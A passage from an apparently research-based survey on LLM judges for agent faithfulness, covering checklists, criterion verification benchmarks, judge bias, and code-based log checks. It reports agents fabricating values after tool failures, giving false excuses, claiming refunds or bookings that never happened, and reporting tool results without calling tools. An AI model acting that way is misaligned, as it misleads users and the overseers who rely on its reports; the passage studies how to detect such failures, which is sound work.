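Splitting the candidate answer into claims worked badly for omissions because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers with this method, compared with 87% when it split the reference answer instead. The method would also miss the omission of "non-refundable" in the earlier answer. On misconceptions, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as an overall judgment for all four judges, and significantly better for two. Since faithfulness doesn't cover omissions, the misconception results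 are mild evidence for scoring it claim by claim.

Splitting the source would catch the missing "non-refundable", but it is hard to use with agents because a search that returns forty flights contains hundreds of facts, and a good answer leaves out nearly all of them. When models wrote their own answers to 50 of the ASQA questions, judges that split the reference rejected most of the full answers as incomplete, though some of them may have been.

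The main experiment couldn't show how often each method rejects a good answer that is worded differently from the reference, because its correct answers were word-for-word copies. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured false rejections on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, assessed 160 of these responses either by giving an overall verdict or by answering several general yes/no questions about faithfulness. A response passed the checklist only if every answer was yes.

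| Method | Faithful responses passed | Hallucinated responses caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

Using three checks worked about as well as asking for an overall verdict, but using ten worked much worse. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed a check that forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, because those answers had to combine several passages and the human annotators had accepted the light inference this takes. The way the verdicts were combined also mattered, since 75.0% of the faithful responses passed when the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict.

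The arithmetic is the same as for the worst-claim rule. Asgari and colleagues calculate that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good answers, only about 60% of good answers will pass all ten, even though no single check would look faulty.

Another test used reports that agents might write about security weaknesses in twelve simulated cloud systems. Six human-written checks per system passed 95.8% of the correct reports and caught every flawed one. Twelve checks written by a model passed only 4.2% of the correct reports, mostly because they required things the task hadn't asked for, such as advice on fixing the problems. The overall verdict passed every correct report, but also every report that had missed a planted weakness. Checking items one by one was clearly better than an overall verdict here when the checks were good, but the bad checks were nearly useless.

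For general quality, which is closer to helpfulness, the evidence is mixed. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested eight judge models with six ways of generating a checklist. They applied the checklist only to answers that the judge had rated inconsistently without one. When judges chose the better of two answers, the checklist made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, as a helpfulness judge does, it made no significant difference in any combination. *Judge Anything* (2025), which covers models that judge images and other media as well as text, instead found that checklists helped with scores but not with pairs. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), breaking a rubric into sub-criteria slightly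 lowered the agreement between judges on two datasets.

Lists of criteria seem to work better when they come from a known right answer. According to *Thomson* (2026), a report on language models for legal work, a judge model's overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with those of legal experts. Criteria derived from a reference answer to each question closed most of the remaining gap, but this option exists only on a test set.

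### Can a judge verify a single criterion?

All of these methods assume that the judge gets individual verdicts right. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 criteria, each paired with an agent's output. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern coding sessions, where the judge has to read a log of messages and tool calls that averages 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently decided whether each output met its criterion. They agreed 90.4% of the time (kappa 0.808), and the researchers rechecked the evidence where the groups disagreed.

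In the coding sessions, the agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that always said yes would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{met criteria judged met}}{\text{all met criteria}} + \frac{\text{unmet criteria judged unmet}}{\text{all unmet criteria}}\right)$$

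A judge that always says yes would score 50% on this measure. Of the 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding, with 89.4%. Measured against the final labels, the two groups of people scored 95.4% and 93.6% on research and 94.8% and 86.2% on coding. The best judge in each area therefore scored between the two groups, even though the groups had an advantage because the final labels came largely from their own verdicts.

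Even so, a judge that gets 90% of single verdicts right would get every verdict right on only about a third of ten-item lists, if its errors were independent. Most judges also scored well below the best one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% on coding overall and 72.1% on criteria about tool use. Tool use matters for faithfulness because an agent's evidence comes mainly from its tools. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

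In many of the errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, an answer described a filter that blocks copied code, and the judge rejected it because the answer didn't call the filter a "necessary mitigation measure".

Peng and colleagues then tried common ways of improving or speeding up the judges, using six models and a fifth of the data:

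- **Changing the prompt.** Telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete compliance raised the weakest of the six models by 11.8 points on coding. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to prompts, but the same instruction cost the strongest model 9.2 points, so strong models aren't immune.
- **Checking several criteria at once.** This saves money, because the judge reads the log only once. On research reports it changed accuracy by a few points in either direction. On coding, every model lost accuracy once it had to check four or five criteria together. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria and 35.4 with five, which would bring it down to roughly the level of guessing.
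- **Taking a majority vote.** Running the same judge several times helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

Voting has limits because it only removes random errors. If a judge is right with probability $p$ each time, and $k$ is odd, a majority of $k$ votes is right with probability:

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

If a single vote is right with probability $p$, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability 0.90 when $p$ is 0.8, but only 0.22 when $p$ is 0.3. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its overall accuracy was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. Asking different models might work better, since the errors of three of the strongest judges overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding.

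### Why do other tests report higher agreement?

Two other benchmarks report fewer problems with their judges. In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists scored 100 agent sessions, and the judge matched their scores exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. In *iPrefBench*, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria in 100 sessions, with a kappa of 0.89.

Neither figure is a balanced accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the results from RuVerBench. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of met criteria but only 75% of unmet ones. With RuVerBench's mix of coding criteria, it would agree with people 94% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Kappa partly corrects for the imbalance between met and unmet criteria, and 0.89 is still high. It exceeds the 0.808 between the two groups of people in RuVerBench, which suggests that the criteria in *iPrefBench* are easier to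 judge.

Ning and colleagues give their judge the user's profile and the details that the agent was supposed to find out, so it can compare the booked time with the right one. A judge scoring live traffic doesn't have this information. Only one person labeled each session, so there is no measure of how often two people would have agreed.

Partial credit did little harm in *Agent-ValueBench*, perhaps because psychologists had proofread every list and rewritten the unsound items, and the judge had a description of the behavior that would earn each score. By contrast, in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of research agents, adding a partial-credit level lowered the agreement between judges and people by about 20 percentage points.

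In *Agent-ValueBench*, the most common disagreement was over criteria that the psychologists scored 1 and the judge scored 2, so the judge sometimes gave full credit for a partly met criterion. This may be partly because the psychologists' scoring sheet included a tie-breaking rule that favors the lower score, and the judge's prompt didn't. By contrast, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found judges stricter than human experts, probably because the two treated partly met criteria differently.

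RuVerBench is the better guide for long agent logs, although its results may still be optimistic. Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and a developer's own list may well contain some. Agreement also varies between criteria on the same list. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers, replacing one human rater with a model didn't lower the raters' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. A developer can find criteria like the other 12 only by checking each criterion against human ratings.

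### What the list leaves out

A list of checks measures only what its author thought of. Asgari and colleagues tested this objection by adding a real weakness to each of their twelve cloud systems after the checks were written, then having the judge grade reports that didn't mention that weakness. The hand-written checks caught none of the twelve omissions.

An open-ended question can help a checklist catch omissions. After a model was given 36 reports labeled good or bad, it added a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The revised list caught all twelve omissions, including the eight that weren't among the labeled examples. But when the researchers asked Claude Opus to review the list for ambiguity and gaps, it deleted this question for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". After four rounds of review, the list caught 25.0% of the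 omissions in one run and 8.3% in another.

This objection applies less to claim-level scoring, because the claims come from the answer itself and nobody has to foresee them. Claim-level scoring can therefore run on live traffic without preparation. Task-specific helpfulness lists can be used there only if a model writes a new one for every request. Developers who generate lists this way should first test them on answers they know to be good, since the model-written checks for the security reports would have rejected nearly all the good answers.

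## How well does a faithfulness score detect hallucinations by agents?

Developers often use a faithfulness score to detect hallucinations by flagging any answer that scores below the pass threshold. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well this works. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of hallucination-free answers that it passes.

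Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them contain fabrications. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would sort them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. This share is the judge's precision. It is low because sound answers outnumber fabricated ones by 19 to 1, so a mistake on one sound answer in ten produces more flags than all the fabrications together. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that contain fabrications, the general formula is:

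$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

The same judge would have a precision of 89% on a benchmark where half the answers are hallucinated, 67% if a fifth of the answers contained fabrications, and 7% if only one in a hundred did. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic. Sensitivity and specificity change less between the two, although they depend on how subtle the hallucinations are.

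The passes look better. Of the 865 answers that pass, 10 contain a fabrication, which is 1.2% instead of the original 5%. But the judge flagged 13.5% of all answers, so reading the flag rate as the hallucination rate would make the agent look almost three times as bad as it is. (A later section explains how to correct for this.)

A stricter threshold catches more fabrications but also raises more false alarms. In this example, a judge that still catches 40 fabrications reaches a precision of 80% only if it flags at most 10 of the 950 sound answers, which is a specificity of about 0.99. A five-point scale allows only four thresholds, so there may be none that comes close to this performance.

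### When a tool returns nothing usable

One of the clearest cases of hallucination is when an agent makes up a value after a tool fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a benchmark of 1,024 cases that test for this. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool can supply, such as a bank balance, a patient's latest hemoglobin reading or the status of a flight. The accounts, patients and flights are fictional, so the model can't know the answer from training. The software forces the agent to call the tool, which returns the same unusable result however often the agent retries.

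There are eight kinds of unusable result. In two, the tool reports an error, and in the other six it reports the status "ok" but doesn't return a usable value. A reply counts as dishonest if it presents a value anyway, or if it declines to answer and gives a false reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest replies when instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned, as a company might instruct it.

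| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A response without the relevant field | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | OK | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |

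Overall, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest. The agent told the truth every time the tool reported that it had failed, and was dishonest most often when something else appeared where the value belonged. These figures cover 688 of the 1,024 cases. In the other 336, the question asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so an agent could truthfully decline for that reason.

The rate also depended on the instructions. Without the sentence about relying on the tool's value, it was 10.2%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents, it was 24.7%, although that test used a slightly different procedure. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine toolkits and found that none includes instructions for what the agent should do when a tool fails.

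The researchers required the agent to begin its reply with a line declaring whether retrieval was "OK" or had "FAILED", and explained when to choose "FAILED". This reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. Telling the agent to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, only reduced the rate to 6.5%.

The status line can also be used to detect fabrications without a judge model. When the agent declared a failure, its reply was honest more than 99.6% of the time, while 46–49% of replies without that declaration were fabrications. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would declare a failure after the tool had worked. A developer should measure that before adopting the line, since an agent that too often declares failures that didn't happen won't be much use.

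The main results come from one fairly old model. Sethi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In all three, the instruction to rely on the tool's value again increased fabrication, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Smaller models fabricated more, so current frontier models may well fabricate less than the models tested.

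### Would a faithfulness judge catch these replies?

The study's own judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the question, the tool's result, the reply and a description of the tool's purpose. It agreed with a human annotator on 94.4% of the cases within the tool's scope (kappa 0.89) and identified all ten fabrications in the sample. But the sample had only 30 replies, and a judge that catches three-quarters of fabrications would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

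This judge's rubric was also written for exactly this kind of failure, unlike general faithfulness rubrics. The next table applies three of those general rubrics to five possible replies. The user has asked for an account balance, and the tool has returned "#Zx!!" with the status "ok". The entries are inferred from the rubrics' texts, not measured. They assume that the judge sees the tool's result, which Bedrock's general prompt doesn't guarantee.

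| Reply | Bedrock, general prompt | Strands | Arize, conversation-level judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest report:** the service returned something unreadable, so I can't give you the balance. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **False excuse:** I'm not able to access account balances. | Pass, as an evasive reply | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Hedged value:** the balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. | Pass | Pass | Pass |
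| **Invented value:** the balance is $4,182.30. | Probably flag | Flag | Flag |
| **Repeated corrupted value:** the balance is #Zx!!. | Probably pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |

A judge using any of the three rubrics should catch the invented balance, because nothing in the history supports it. The false excuse is harder to catch. A judge using Bedrock's general prompt would pass the excuse as evasive because it gives no information about the balance, even though it makes a false claim about the agent itself. A Strands judge could tell from the log that the excuse is false, because the agent had just called a tool that looks up balances, but the rubric has no instruction to check an agent's excuses.

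Judges can also err in the other direction. Sethi and colleagues point out that a judge without the tool's description can't tell a false excuse from a true one. On questions outside the tool's scope, their annotator rejected all ten of the judge's "false excuse" labels in the sample. A second judge model never used the label. On questions within scope, false excuses were rare, making up at most 1.7% of replies under every prompt.

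The more worrying gap is when the agent repeats a corrupted value, because its reply matches the tool's result exactly. A sensible judge might notice that "#Zx!!" is not a balance, but an outdated stock count looks like any other number. An empty result is worse still. If a search for open orders returns no rows and the agent says there are no open orders, the log can look the same whether the agent read the result correctly or mistook a failed search for one that found nothing.

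Agents that pass on a bad value almost never warn the user about it. Such a hedged reply occurred once in 5,111 responses, so it makes little practical difference.

A developer could close part of the gap by adding two rules to the rubric. The first would count a tool result as support for a value only if the result is readable, complete and current. The second would require the judge to treat a reason for not answering as a claim and check it against the log and the tool descriptions. Both rules need testing first, since extra checks can lead a judge to reject good answers.

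### Errors in the middle of a run

Some hallucinations begin well before the agent writes its answer. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, present a benchmark called HaluCheck, and one part of it, HaluAgent, covers these errors. They took logs of real agents and had language models insert errors of three kinds:

- In a planning error, the agent invents a premise and acts on it.
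- In a tool-use error, it makes up a tool or a parameter, or passes an input that doesn't fit the task.
- In a perception error, it calls the right tool and then misreads, omits or distorts the result.

Fourteen judge models had to decide whether a log contained a hallucination. About half of the logs did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On the English logs, GPT-5.4 did best, with 72.4% accuracy. On the Chinese logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.6% and the other 13 models scored between 46% and 55%, close to chance.

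If the judge were 72.4% accurate both on logs with errors and on logs without them, it would flag 36 of the 50 fabrications in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. It would also flag 262 sound answers, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

The judges were also overconfident. They could answer "uncertain" for half a point, but GPT-5.4 did so for only 0.65% of the English agent logs. It chose "uncertain" for 92% of the benchmark's English texts about invented people and things, so it uses the option when it fails to recognize a name. With agent logs, though, a developer can't rely on the judge to flag hard cases for human review.

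Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a judge's accuracy on the HaluAgent benchmark may differ from its accuracy on natural hallucinations. But according to Qiu and colleagues, models that did better on the benchmark also did better at detecting natural hallucinations, which supports using it to choose between judges.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks judges to decide whether a run is hallucinated and to name the step that caused the hallucination, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right final answer. It counts a run as hallucinated if the final answer is wrong, so it measures something closer to correctness than to faithfulness. The benchmark has 693 runs with an average of 7.6 steps, and 443 of the runs are hallucinated.

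Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of 13 models and found the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for guessing. Errors in tool use were the hardest to find. The five proprietary models found an average of 11.6% of them, and GPT-5 found 4.9%, which is below the 7.2% for guessing. One likely reason is that this category includes calls the agent should have made but didn't, so the judge has to notice something missing from the log. The people who labeled the runs had much less trouble with tool use, agreeing on the step 85.4% of the time before they discussed their disagreements.

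These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Liu and colleagues screened the runs with four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed every run on which all four agreed, so the benchmark lacks the cases these models found easy. The figures also come from 2025 models. The drop in accuracy on longer runs is harder to dismiss. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

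### With and without the source

Judges do far better when the source is a document they are given. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations about the same document, with a flaw in a single turn of one conversation in each pair. The judge got credit only if it correctly identified the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The seven types included contradicting an earlier turn, failing to ask for clarification, and inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain.

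The results are Elo ratings, as in chess, where judges play against pairs of conversations. A judge with rating $R_J$ solves a pair with rating $R_P$ with probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_P - R_J)/400}}$$

Invented answers were among the easiest flaws to catch, with a median rating of 849. Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1510, in the middle of the 21 judges, would solve a typical pair with an invented answer about 98% of the time. It would solve a typical pair with a missing request for clarification, rated 1525, only 48% of the time. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, rated 762, would solve a typical pair with an invented answer 38% of the time.

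So a decent judge can spot a fabrication when it has one document, a short conversation and a better conversation for comparison. A faithfulness judge for an agent usually has none of these advantages. The comparison seems to matter, because the judges' ranking changed noticeably (a rank correlation of 0.81) when they scored each conversation separately.

At the other extreme, some claims can't be checked from the conversation by any judge. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked chatbots questions about law, research, medicine and programming over three turns, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. On the research questions, web search made bad references rare (7.0%), but the cited source didn't support the content of 29.5% of claims.

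In one of the benchmark's examples, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and says the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but under its criteria the answers must not change over time. A judge without the paper would have no reason to doubt the claim.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a judge that searches the web, opens the cited pages and PDFs, and reads the relevant parts. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older method that reads only search-result snippets. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The test covered only ten responses, so the lead over SAFE comes from just a few claims.

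The problem with snippets applies to agents too. If the trace stores only the first lines of each page an agent read, a judge may flag a true claim because the supporting passage is missing, or accept a false one because the snippet sounds similar. A judge that goes back to the source avoids this, and it won't accept a claim just because the agent made it in an earlier turn. But it is slower, and it can't see a record, such as a customer's account, as it was when the agent read it if the record has since changed.

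### How much of the trace should the judge see?

The evidence for giving the judge the complete trace is weaker than one might expect. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that saw the agent's final report, the report plus the last 30% of the run, or the whole run. All the judges also saw the task and any files the agent had produced.

The study calls a report unfaithful only if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, when the run doesn't support this. If an agent can't open a file and uses a different one, its report is unfaithful unless it discloses the switch, even if every figure matches the substitute file. An ordinary faithfulness judge might give full marks to a report that doesn't mention the switch, because the figures are all in the history.

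The researchers ran three small open models on working tasks and on broken ones, with faults such as an unreadable file or a missing download. Of the 3,210 runs, 940 were unfaithful. The table shows each judge's AUC for telling unfaithful runs from faithful ones.

| Judge and evidence | Qwen3-14B's runs | Qwen3-8B's runs | Gemma 3 12B's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, final report | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
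| DeepSeek-V3.2, last 30% | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, whole run | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| GPT-4o-mini, final report | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o-mini, last 30% | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole run | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |

Judges scored better with the whole run than with only its last 30% in two of the six comparisons, each time by less than 0.01. On Qwen3-8B's runs, GPT-4o-mini did worse when it read the whole run than when it read only the report. Xu and colleagues suspect that early errors, drafts and irrelevant reasoning distract the judge. Neither judge is a current model, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

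Instead of cutting off the start of every trace, developers would do better to pick out the tool results that bear on the answer, wherever they are, and leave out the rest. The tasks in this study tended to go wrong near the end, and the judge always had the original request. But in a long conversation with a travel agent, the fare that the judge needs may come from a search in the second turn.

Xu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the agent model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, better than any of the judges. But it has to be trained on labeled runs, and customers of a closed model can't use it because they don't have access to the activations.

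Leaving out the tool results is much worse than supplying too much, and people do no better than models without them. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, had three annotators label 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect. They saw a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the right answer. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.877). Gurram compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that checked the runs against the correct tool results. The verdicts differed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could check. The tool results supported the program in 16 of these and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

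In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had run no tool and had made up a plausible result. The annotators' labels were consistent but not valid. A judge model that rates an incomplete trace can have the same problem, and repeating the rating won't reveal it.

### Actions that never happened

An agent may say it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service tasks mentioned earlier. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in the final message of 616 of those (36%). The share of failed runs with such a claim was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently.

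Advani tested five judge models with five prompts, and also gave them the full specification of the task. No combination separated false successes from real ones with an AUC above 0.65. A much simpler classifier, which uses the words and word pairs in the log, reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Confident closing language seems to have misled the judges. They scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the last message contained phrases like "successfully", whether or not the agent had completed the task.

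This is a poor result for judges, but it isn't a direct test of faithfulness. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, which can require knowing what the right outcome was. Advani's false-success labels also depend on whether the task failed and the final message claimed success. An agent that issued a refund but didn't change the address could get this label, yet a faithfulness judge would be right to pass its statement about the refund. Such cases may be few, since a person who checked 100 of the false-success labels agreed with 92, but they show why an AUC of 0.65 doesn't measure how well judges detect unfaithful statements.

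The judges in *MCAIR* reached 0.72 to 0.84 on a similar problem. The difference probably comes from the tasks. When a file won't open, the log contains an error message that contradicts the agent's report. But the log of an airline agent changing the wrong booking can look just like the log of a successful run, with a call, a confirmation and a summary reporting success.

In a simpler failure, an agent reports a tool's result without calling any tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The software that ran the agents was partly to blame, because it let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with the model's own function-calling interface. A developer who sees many unsupported answers should therefore check the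 software before blaming the model.

### Checking the log with code

Code can detect some of these failures without a judge. For example, a few lines can flag an answer that gives today's temperature in Mumbai when the log contains no tool call. Gurram's program counts a run as correct only if the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, the calls left the system in the right state, and the values in the answer come from the right tool results.

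On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with crude word matching and 5.6% with the program. It ran no tool in 94% of the runs, but its answers still matched the task descriptions well because they mentioned the right city or event.

Gurram also tested what happens when software replaces one argument of the agent's first tool call with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The program that checked the answers found that the share of wrong ones rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three judge models found a rise of only 2.5 percentage points in the same runs. The judges saw task descriptions but not the tool results, and the small rise shows how little a judge can detect without those results. The comparison doesn't show that code is better than judges in general.

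The Manchester example is also a good test for a faithfulness check. If the agent reports Manchester's 14 degrees as London's, a check that only looks for the number in the log will pass the claim, even though the log doesn't support it. Gurram's program accepted 49.4% of runs when it checked only the answers, and 41.5% when it also checked the tools, the arguments and the resulting state.

Crude code can be worse than no check. In another experiment, a monitor stopped any answer with a number that appeared in no tool result. It stopped 62 answers, and only 24% of them were wrong, at a time when 56% of all answers were wrong. So it picked out mostly good answers, partly because it mistook the numbering of lists and the parts of dates for unsupported values. (The word-matching score decided which answers were wrong, so these percentages are rough.)

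The full program isn't an option for live traffic either. It works out the right calls from the 38 templates that generated the questions, but real customers don't write from templates. It also relies on the tools being simulations, which lets it recompute every tool result. Narrower checks still work on live traffic, such as whether a successful booking call precedes the words "I've booked". The table gives a possible way to divide the work between the two methods, based on how each operates and not on a direct comparison.

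| Hallucination | Code that checks the log | Judge that reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a result but ran no tool. | Catches it easily | Should catch it, if it looks for the call |
| The answer gives a price that no tool returned. | Catches it, but must allow for totals and currency conversions | Usually catches it |
| The answer gives the right price for the wrong flight. | Misses it unless it also compares flight numbers | Can catch it |
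| The answer repeats a garbled or outdated value. | Catches it if it checks formats and dates | May pass it as grounded |
| The answer misstates the conditions of a fare. | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The tool returned "confirmed", but the airline saved no booking. | Misses it | Misses it |

Because code and judges make different kinds of mistakes, combining them can reduce the false alarms in the first example. Suppose a code check has the same sensitivity of 0.8 and specificity of 0.9 as the judge, and that their errors are independent. If a person reviews only the answers that both flag, they will see 32 fabrications and 9 or 10 false alarms among the 1,000 answers, for a precision of 77%, but miss 18 of the 50 fabrications. If they review every answer that either flags, they will miss only 2 fabrications but have to read about 180 false alarms. Reviewing only the answers that both flag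 is suitable for travel tips, but for refunds and doses it is better to review every answer that either flags.

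## What moves a score besides the quality it is named after?

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong score. Some of the error is random, as when the same judge gives the same answer different scores on different runs. The rest is systematic, such as consistently scoring long answers too high.

### What averaging can fix

In a simple model, the score from run $r$ has three parts:

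$$s_r = q + b + e_r$$

Here $q$ is the score the answer deserves, $b$ is the systematic error and $e_r$ is the random error in that run. If the random errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of an average over $k$ runs is:

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Averaging a judge's scores over more runs reduces its random error but not its bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.15 to a reply because it is long, and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical error is 0.18 with one run and 0.153 with ten, and no number of runs brings it below 0.15.

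Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured random variation in scores by running three open models as judges three times with identical prompts. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, which is close to a faithfulness check. In the other, it picked the better of two chatbot conversations. The first two columns of numbers show how well a judge's own runs agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is the usual standard for good agreement. The other columns show balanced accuracy on the summaries.

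| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | One run | Majority of three | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The newer models were more consistent, and current ones may be even more so. Voting added one to three percentage points. Turning off the randomness made each judge perfectly consistent but no more accurate.

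Random errors matter more when the scores are close together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single answers and found that ratings changed with the random seed and bunched near the top of the scale. If nearly every reply is rated "very helpful" or better, a change of one label can reverse the order of two replies.

Systematic differences between judges can affect scores much more than random variation between runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between runs made up 7.8% of the variance in scores. Differences between judges made up 32%, about half of it from general strictness and most of the rest from judges' reactions to particular essays. The strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average,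 although all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Sunkavalli notes that repeating runs makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Length and extra detail

Longer answers are often more thorough, so a model trained on people's preferences can learn to favor length itself. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4, as a judge, favored longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. It also cites an analysis that attributes most of this advantage to the extra information in longer answers. To separate the effect of length from the effect of information, an experiment has to add words without adding information.

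*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judge models for length bias with 50 pairs, each consisting of an answer and an expanded version with no new factual content. On a measure where zero means no preference, three judges favored the expanded version, by 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44, while a Claude model slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). All four were good at telling a complete answer from a truncated one, so the three with a length bias overrated padding even though they could recognize missing content.

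An answer's length can raise or lower its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during training, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A language model had rewritten one solution in each pair to be at least two to three times longer. The oldest type of reward model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the long one and 49.5% when it was the short one. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. One based on Llama picked it 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was long.

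A detailed rubric may reduce a judge's preference for long answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), recent judges that graded against a rubric gave long answers no advantage. But a helpfulness rubric that rewards anticipating the user's needs makes it easier for padding to raise a score than one that lists the points an answer must contain. A developer can test for this by having a model pad a hundred replies without adding facts, then scoring both versions.

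### Confident wording

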